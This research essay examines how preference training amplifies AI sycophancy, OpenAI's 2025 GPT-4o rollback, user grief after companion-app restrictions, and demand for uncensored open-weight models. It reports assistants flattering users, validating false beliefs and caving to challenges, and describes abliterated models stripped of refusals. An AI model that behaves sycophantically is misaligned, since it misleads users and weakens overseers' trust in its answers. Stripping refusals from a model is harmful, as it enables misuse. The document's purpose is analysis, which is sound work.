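The choices recorded by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that many people would pick the agreeable setting because it feels better, but this may have a downside. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and the neutral assistant was merely impartial, so an assistant may not need to argue with users to avoid lowering their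 satisfaction.

The study assigned the styles at random, so it doesn't show whether agreement most harms the people who would choose it. This is a concern because overconfident users may turn criticism off, just as they may decline it when an assistant offers it. Researchers could ask participants which style they want, assign one regardless of the answer, and then compare the decisions of people who wanted agreement and got it with the decisions of people who wanted agreement but were challenged.

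Until somebody runs that experiment, developers can safely let users control an assistant's tone, how often it interrupts and whether it argues about matters of taste. They should be more cautious about letting users turn off corrections of checkable errors or warnings about serious harm. The woman with the meal-delivery business can reasonably turn off comments on her menu. It is less reasonable for her to turn off warnings about the guaranteed 20% return, because the neighbours who would lose their money had no say in the setting.

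## How user approval shapes the next model

Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from its training, which often rewards replies that people have approved of. If those people slightly prefer agreement, training can give the assistant a strong tendency to agree.

### From one choice to a trained habit

Suppose a company has two replies to the woman's meal-delivery plan. One accepts her figure of 2,000 subscribers, and the other says that nothing supports it. A rater chooses the reply they prefer. The company collects many such choices and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score, r. Fitting means finding the scores that minimise this loss across all the comparisons:

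loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the sigmoid in the loss is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen reply wins. The loss is 0.69 if both replies have the same score, 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

Now suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55 times in 100, and the replies differ in no other way. If d is the agreeing reply's lead in score, the total loss is

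−55 × log sigmoid(d) − 45 × log sigmoid(−d)

The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals 0.55, so d is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. So far, the reward model has only recorded the raters' preference accurately.

The preference grows in the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which

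chance of a reply after training ∝ chance before × exp(β × r)

The number β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. In the example, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by exp(β × d), or (0.55/0.45)^β. The table shows the result for a model that agreed half the time before training.

| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agrees after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
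| 5 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% |

Raters chose the correction 45 times in 100. When β is 1, the assistant agrees with the user as often as raters preferred agreement, but when β is 20, it almost always agrees.

Something similar happens if a company skips this training and instead has the assistant write several drafts, then sends the one with the highest score. If half the drafts agree with the user and only agreement raises the score, the best of four will agree 94% of the time. This is true even if agreement raises the score only slightly, because only the ranking of the drafts matters.

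### When training favours correction instead

Real replies also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, so a reward model may score a good correction above an agreeing reply. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

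The reward models therefore scored correction above agreement on most prompts. When Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of drafts, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. So the same method can make an assistant more or less sycophantic, depending on the reward model.

The model's starting habits matter too. In the worked example, setting β to 10 raises the share of replies that agree with a false claim from 50% to 88%, but a model that started at 1% would reach only about 7%.

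A very good correction can also outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose raters narrowly prefer agreement to most corrections, but one correction in ten explains the problem so well that they choose it 99 times in 100. It would score about 4.6 points higher than the agreeing reply, and training would soon favour it. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy partly by giving raters better corrections to choose from.

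### What raters have rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first systematic evidence that matching a user's views helps predict which reply people prefer. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same.

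The largest effects were about 6 percentage points, so the worked example's figure of 55 choices in 100 is realistic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though not always the strongest. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies had an advantage because the researchers had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 drafts.

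Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning with the Claude 2 reward model, while using that reward model to select the best of several drafts reduced others. The model being trained was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, however, that agreement is often right. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each reply endorsed it. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between the replies people chose and the ones they rejected.

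| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen reply agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, more minus less | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference when a factual claim was valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

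Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and argue that this undermines the simple story that people's feedback teaches models to flatter. They are right that much of the preference is harmless, because an assistant should agree with a valid claim. But with ties excluded, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets. That is more than the 55% in the worked example, so strong optimisation could still make agreeing a habit. Some of those replies may have won for other reasons, since these figures don't control for accuracy or length.

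The most worrying Arena result is in the last row. Voters there favoured agreement even more when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter than when users made valid factual claims. Participants in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable reply, so a developer's choice of dataset affects what its assistant learns.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

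The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish a test that removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

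Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no sycophancy test to check their concern. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". GPT-4o itself remained available, and OpenAI later set its retirement for February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

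*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four OpenAI employees who said that users in the trial preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither post mentions whether people returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH validated users too eagerly and tried too hard to keep conversations going.

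The return rates are valuable evidence because they record behaviour, but they don't show that flattery brought people back, since the update also changed memory and other features. Neither OpenAI nor the article gives the size of the increase or the length of the trial. The public reaction is also hard to interpret, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have liked flattery less than other users did.

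The rollback also restored a version, from late March, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and it was one of them.

### Ratings of conversations that users regretted

Ratings given straight after a reply can miss harm that appears later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, searched a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The most common form was sycophantic validation, such as Claude confirming a user's belief that government agencies were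 following them.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgments or taken actions out of line with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

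The two groups contain different conversations, and nobody rated the same advice twice, so the ratings can't show whether users approve at first and change their minds after acting. The researchers also identified the harmful cases partly from expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. Someone who sent a message and was pleased with the result would not have been included in it.

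People who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, and most of them said they still believed it. Asking for ratings later would therefore help only if users had found out by then that something was wrong.

*Who's in Charge?* also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured such replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts designed to invite them and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They then used the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies to each prompt. The share of harmful replies did not clearly rise or fall, so the reward model neither amplified the preference seen in users' ratings nor corrected the problem.

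### Remedies and the evidence for them

Changing who rates the replies is one option. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, the human raters were non-experts without internet access who judged replies to someone else's misconception. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Experts should help most in those cases, though the experiment included none for comparison. Shapira and colleagues also suggest, as a conjecture, that someone other than the person who wrote the prompt should judge the replies, because people who share a misconception may reward a model for repeating it. This would fit the finding that a higher share of Arena voters than MultiPref annotators favoured factually wrong agreement, but the two groups also saw different prompts.

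Developers can also correct the data. Movva and colleagues improved their reward model's performance on safety questions by reversing 1,000 Arena votes against refusals, but they did not test the effect on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples where the user needs correcting.

Another method keeps the votes unchanged but subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not test the method. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer has to recognise both the agreement and the false claim,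 which is much harder when the reply is about a business plan than when it answers a trivia question.

Delayed ratings would let people judge advice after seeing how it turned out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its two posts report no results. The company could ask the woman to rate the assistant's advice three months after her launch, when she would know how many subscribers she had. It would collect far fewer ratings this way, and people who had given up on the assistant might not reply.

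Written principles help if training follows them. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations they showed the Claude 2 reward model, it selected consistently less sycophantic replies. But OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

Principles can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

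A separate sycophancy test would have given OpenAI stronger evidence than its testers' unease to weigh against the favourable user trial. The company promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. But testing alone doesn't remove sycophancy. Anthropic had a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, yet Sharma and colleagues found that its Claude 1.3 model wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. A good test also has to include users who are right, or an assistant could pass by contradicting everyone.

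Of these remedies, changing the reward has the most direct experimental support, either by adding a penalty or by asking for truthfulness. Tests are still worth adding because they show whether the other changes worked.

### Why a sycophantic model doesn't prove demand

Training an assistant on people's choices doesn't mean that people chose the resulting assistant, so a company can't justify a flattering one on those grounds. In the worked example, each rater chose between two replies, and nobody chose an assistant that agrees 98% of the time. A person could enjoy the more flattering reply in most comparisons and still reject an assistant that would praise her plan regardless of its quality.

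Some sycophancy also has little to do with anyone's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, without any further ratings or training, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Some users do want an agreeable assistant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. A company could find out how many people would choose flattery on reflection by letting them use both kinds of assistant for several weeks, showing them what each had got wrong, and then asking which one they wanted to keep.

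## When companion apps restrict what they used to allow

People tend to react more strongly when an assistant stops doing something than when it never did it. They may have built habits around the behaviour or paid for it. On a companion app, where a chatbot plays a friend or partner, they may also see the character as a particular individual.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, helps explain the difference. Suppose a feature is worth 10 points of satisfaction to a user, and losses count double. Getting the feature adds 10 points and losing it takes away 20, so she ends up 10 points less satisfied than if the app had never offered it.

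Identity discontinuity is the feeling that a familiar character has become someone else. Losing a feature is not enough to cause it. Ru (2026) argues in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that whether an agent is still the same one matters only to people who already cared which agent it was.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the owner of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for all users without warning. The feature had been part of a subscription costing $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. When users tried to start erotic role-play, their companions now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier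 version.

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names.

| Reddit posts | Before the change | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative, per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive, per day | 24 | 60 |
| Containing mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
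| Containing the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

On average, the daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise.

To check for grief, two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. They found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the companion and 40 to losing the companion. De Freitas told Infobae, in *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026), that people used the language of mourning, not of customer complaints, but the posts contain plenty of both. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds as used mental-health terms, and 38% of the negative ones contained words such as "money",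 "company" or "rejection".

The final version of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, reports a larger rise in negative posts about Replika than the earlier paper. The share of negative posts went from 13% to 38%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026), while the daily averages in the earlier paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. The two versions appear to have used different software to classify the posts, so it is more certain that the share rose than by how much.

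These percentages don't measure the share of Replika users who were unhappy. The number of people who posted, 3,784, is about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users De Freitas and colleagues cite, and the jump in posting suggests the change drew in people with complaints. A post containing "refund" doesn't show that anyone got one, and the study had no data on cancellations.

But Luka's total user numbers could have been just as misleading. If the change had badly hurt one user in a thousand, that would be 2,500 people, and the total would hardly have moved even if they had all left. Reddit moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

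### What users mourned

In a separate survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things and rate their reactions on 100-point scales. Users expected to mourn their companion (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be about equally disappointed to lose Replika or their favourite app, so the companion differed from other products more in expected grief than in expected disappointment. The survey ran on Replika's official forums, which probably attract its most devoted users.

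The researchers also ran two experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. One, with 320 people, varied whether the companion turned cold and whether users could go back to the old version. The other, with 302 people, tested technical improvements. The table gives average ratings of how much the companion's identity seemed to have changed and how much users would mourn the original.

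| Imagined update | Changed identity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| No change | – | 8.5 |
| No change, with the option to go back | 23.0 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | – | 50.6 |
| Companion turns cold, with the option to go back | 70.1 | 39.0 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Understands language better | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Can love hundreds of other users too | 57.2 | 40.0 |

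When the companion became better at understanding language and lost nothing, people still felt that its identity had changed considerably. But they expected to mourn only slightly more than if it had not changed. Feeling that a companion's identity has changed therefore seems to cause much grief only when the change also damages the relationship.

When the companion had turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning, but people still mourned more than those whose companion had stayed the same. The option also slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. All of these people were predicting how they would feel about an imaginary update, and some might have got used to a real one.

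### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some users treated GPT-4o as a companion. When GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that its final shutdown was set for 13 February 2026.

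The *Nature Human Behaviour* study also covered this change and found that the share of negative posts in ChatGPT forums rose from 20% to 33%. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*, sadness was much stronger among Replika users, while ChatGPT users expressed more anger and surprise.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag over nine days in August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user said of a character they had named, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A person running a creative business called the sudden removal "a huge blow".

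Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model included demands for rights or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the figure was 52%. But posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. People who felt coerced may therefore have protested differently without being any sadder, though 31 posts are too few to be sure.

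The sample also came from only 381 accounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a much larger collection, with about 57,400 posts that could be sorted by theme. Around 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Even from a larger sample of protesters, we can learn little about the people who didn't protest, many of whom may not have noticed the switch.

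Users may also have been mistaken about what had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic and concluded that they were not. The newer models may still have seemed colder for other reasons, such as their wording or how much they praised people.

### Character.AI's limits for teenagers

Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said it would first limit them to two hours a day and then lower the limit. It was working on other features for teenagers, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children.

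Child-safety advocates praised the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), but it also raised questions about how the company would check ages. Some parents had wanted more protection. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed in early 2026 to settle several suits by families who said their teenagers had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the site. Neither these families nor the #Keep4o protesters are a random sample of parents or ChatGPT users, but the families' case shows why a company can't judge a limit only by the reactions of the people it restricts.

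Even a well-justified limit can hurt people who have become dependent. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that losing the chatbots could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm. She asked the state to issue a public warning. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenage online safety, announced the change widely, and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

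Character.AI's finances don't show how many users it lost over the ban. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment* (2026) reports that revenue grew during 2026, reaching about $5.3 million in August, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Computing alone cost about $56 million between January and August. Revenue could have grown even if many teenagers had left, because the company had introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

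### China's rules on humanlike services

In July 2026, two of China's most popular assistants stopped letting people create their own characters, including companions and tutors. The rules behind the change, which took effect on 15 July, require companies to warn against excessive use and intervene when they detect signs of addiction, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. The rules also ban content that encourages dependence at the expense of real relationships.

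On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao's more than 300 million monthly users that the feature would close on 15 July. Alibaba announced on 4 July that it would disable humanlike and user-created characters in Qwen on 10 July. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, in June.

*China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that users protested about losing their chat histories. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, Ma and Zhang (2026) report that some people on the social media site Weibo objected because of their long-term companionship with the characters, while others saw the shutdown as a way to run the business more efficiently and comply with the rules. They were writing in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and don't say how common either view was. Doubao's 300 million users include everyone who used the assistant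 for any purpose, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost a companion.

The rules exempt tools for work and target services that offer sustained emotional interaction, yet the companies shut down all their custom characters. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Some users may have lost a harmless tutor because the company didn't think it was worth keeping.

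### Refusal, changed personality and lack of notice

Users who protest after a restriction may be objecting to the assistant's refusals, the change in its personality, or the lack of warning. The evidence is strongest for the second, since it shows that users grieve when the relationship changes.

Refusals alone can't explain users' reactions. Only Replika's subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but De Freitas and colleagues cite reports suggesting that free users also felt the change because their companions' personalities seemed different. GPT-4o's users were upset about losing a particular model, and none of the main themes Lai describes is about refusals.

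*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) compares reactions to many such events. It found that how much a change damaged the relationship was the most consistent predictor of how badly people reacted. Changes that removed or restricted features that supported the relationship led to larger immediate increases in expressions of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

Those features can include things the companion now refuses to do, so a refusal is hard to separate from a change in personality. A companion that used to flirt and now says "let's change the subject" has both refused and changed its personality. The cold companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment also rejected users' attempts to spend time with it. A better test would compare a companion that stays warm while explaining a new limit with one that turns cold but still does everything it did before.

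The effect of notice is less clear, because the cases also differ in what users lost.

| Case | Notice | What the company offered |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | None | Return to the old version after seven weeks, for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI advertised GPT-5, but some users said GPT-4o's removal came without warning | Return of the model within days |
| Character.AI, 2025 | 27 days | Shrinking time limits, other features and lists of support services |
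| Doubao, 2026 | 12 days | Access to old chats until 15 October |
| Qwen, 2026 | 6 days for humanlike characters | Users lost access to their old chats |

Comparing Replika's unannounced change with the advertised launch of GPT-5 doesn't establish that notice softened the reaction. Replika's users were more likely to see their chatbot as a partner, and people who see a new model advertised don't learn from the advertisement that they are about to lose the old one. According to Ru, *Disrupted Companionship* covers 30 events and links poor support during a change to worse reactions. That is some reason to think preparation helps, though companies that prepare users well may also make gentler changes.

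In February 2026, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn wrote in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed how these relationships should end. Among these cases, Character.AI came closest by gradually reducing chat time, but Halpern was still worried. Even so, companies should give notice, because it lets people save their conversations and say goodbye. Letting users return to the old version would probably help more, but a company can't offer that when the old behaviour put people in danger.

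These protests also don't show that people would have rejected a companion that had the same limits from the start. Luka could test this, because people who joined Replika after January 2023 could not restore the old version. It could compare how long they stayed with how long earlier users had stayed before the ban to estimate demand for the feature itself, although the bad publicity may also have changed who signed up. Until there is such evidence, a company that expects to need a limit should set it at launch, before users have paid for the behaviour or grown attached to a character that depends on it.

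## Demand for uncensored models

Users who dislike an assistant's refusals can look for a model that refuses less. Many of these are altered versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. People share the altered versions for free on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing AI models, and the smaller ones run on a home computer.

Other people pay a company to run an uncensored model for them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes Venice.ai, which charges $0.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its general uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. Venice also sells access to mainstream models such as Claude, so not all of its customers come for fewer refusals. Another seller, Featherless, recommends different models for fiction and for security work in *best uncensored ai models 2026* (2026), and promises not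 to store what customers write.

Membership in Muah.AI, an app for erotic role-play, costs $19.99 to $99.99 a month. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that the app ran on two renamed uncensored models and that higher tiers added more powerful models such as GPT-4o. The customers who pay most are therefore paying at least partly for more capable models.

### Counting the models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions included words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay". The search found 8,608 repositories, published by 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025.

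The 8,608 models probably include some that were counted because of the word "roleplay" but refuse as much as any other model. Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for five unaltered models. Sokhansanj had picked the 20 partly for signs of alteration, so this result doesn't show how many of the 8,608 belong in the count.

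The number of new models per month rose most in the second half of 2024. Growth later slowed, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to alter. The top five accounts received 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. The study's abstract gives 60.6% as the share for the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, so it must be a mistake.

Later counts are hard to compare with this one. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, says that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, a common type of uncensored model, compared with about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these were original altered models, while 8,164 were compressed copies that run on cheaper computers. An AI model sorted the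 search results for this count and rejected 30% as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions.

In the 10a Labs data, publishers released about 89 original models a month for 22 months, then about 338 a month from November 2025. The increase followed the release of a free tool that automated making uncensored models, so it mainly shows that they had become easier to make.

### From downloads to users

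A repository count measures supply, because a model that nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. Public requests to the most active publisher of compressed copies are one better sign of demand. 10a Labs found about 3,000 discussions in that publisher's request system, and 80% of what the publisher releases is uncensored.

Downloads are a closer measure of demand, but Hugging Face doesn't report them per person, and no formula converts them into active users. Someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer each day may download it again every time, and an automated test can do the same without anyone reading the output. The counts also include researchers studying misuse and people who try a model once out of curiosity. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

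Comparing uncensored models with unaltered ones is more informative, because the same flaws affect both figures.

| Models | Period | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 uncensored repositories | To September 2025 | 43.1 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one unaltered model | To September 2025 | 38.4 million |
| Small Qwen2.5 models together | 2025 | Over 750 million |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 2025 | Over 500 million |
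| 851,000 models on Hugging Face | June 2020 to August 2025 | 2.2 billion |

Together, these figures suggest that uncensored models receive roughly 2% of downloads. The first two come from Sokhansanj, who had no download data for about a tenth of the uncensored repositories. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report the next two, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports the last.

Their share of actual use may be even lower. These figures leave out hosted services, through which many people use mainstream open models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large hosted service. Individual newer uncensored models can still be popular. In June 2026, Hugging Face listed 437,000 downloads for one altered version of Google's Gemma 4, though another had about 5,000.

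Mainstream assistants have many more users. Even if each of the 43.1 million downloads came from a different person, those people would equal only about a seventh of Doubao's 300 million monthly users. This comparison leaves out an unknown number of people who use uncensored models through apps such as Muah.AI.

### Why people use them

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running AI models on one's own computer. Members wanted to keep their data private and avoid usage fees and company updates that broke their work. One member used a model in therapy and had to protect patients' privacy. But any downloaded model offers these benefits, so they better explain why people leave ChatGPT than why they want a model that never refuses.

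Other reasons did concern refusals. Members complained about "paternalistic" safety filters and used uncensored models for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic role-play. The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025. The study doesn't measure how common each motive was.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) found that 34% of 573,000 English conversations in WildChat asked for fiction, and 10% were sexually explicit. But 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%. Downloads of uncensored models could be similarly concentrated among a few enthusiasts who try every new release.

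The WildChat users were talking to ordinary OpenAI models, so their requests show that they wanted certain content, but not that they would switch models to get it. Not everyone who enjoys role-play wants fewer limits. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which studied Reddit posts by Character.AI users, found that many thought their chats had too little sex and violence, while others complained that the chatbots went too far.

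10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model.

| Type of application | Share |
|---|---|
| General chatbot | 37% |
| Security tool | 16% |
| Document processing | 16% |
| Sexual role-play or stories | 6% |
| Other | 25% |

These figures probably understate sexual role-play, because people can role-play with a model directly without publishing an application. In a separate classification, 10a Labs judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious, a category that includes tools for fraud and malware. The others could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes.

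Some of these programmers may not have cared about refusals. About 30% of the applications used a single family of uncensored models, mainly because a popular program for installing models offers it by default. Summarising documents seldom requires a model that never refuses, so many programmers may have chosen that family for convenience. New applications also became more common from mid-2025, as that program matured and before the surge in altered models. Easier access may have revealed a demand that already existed, so this growth doesn't show that people wanted uncensored models more than before.

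Evidence of harmful use by individuals is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored AI, and that a cybercrime forum user recommended that someone planning scam calls use a tool for removing a model's refusals. It also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. These examples don't show how much of the total use is harmful or legitimate.

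### No limits, fewer mistakes or different rules

Download counts for uncensored models don't separate users who only needed a more accurate assistant from those who wanted looser limits. The woman with the meal-delivery business might download one because her assistant refused to write any letter asking neighbours for money. If it had offered to write an honest letter, she might never have looked elsewhere. But if she insisted on guaranteeing a 20% return, a more accurate assistant would still refuse, and only one with looser limits would do.

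Some objections are political, and greater accuracy wouldn't satisfy them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for altering models, told NPR that "this very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Some r/LocalLLaMA members similarly liked open models because they could set their own safety standards. People who hold this view may want to set strict limits of their own on some subjects.

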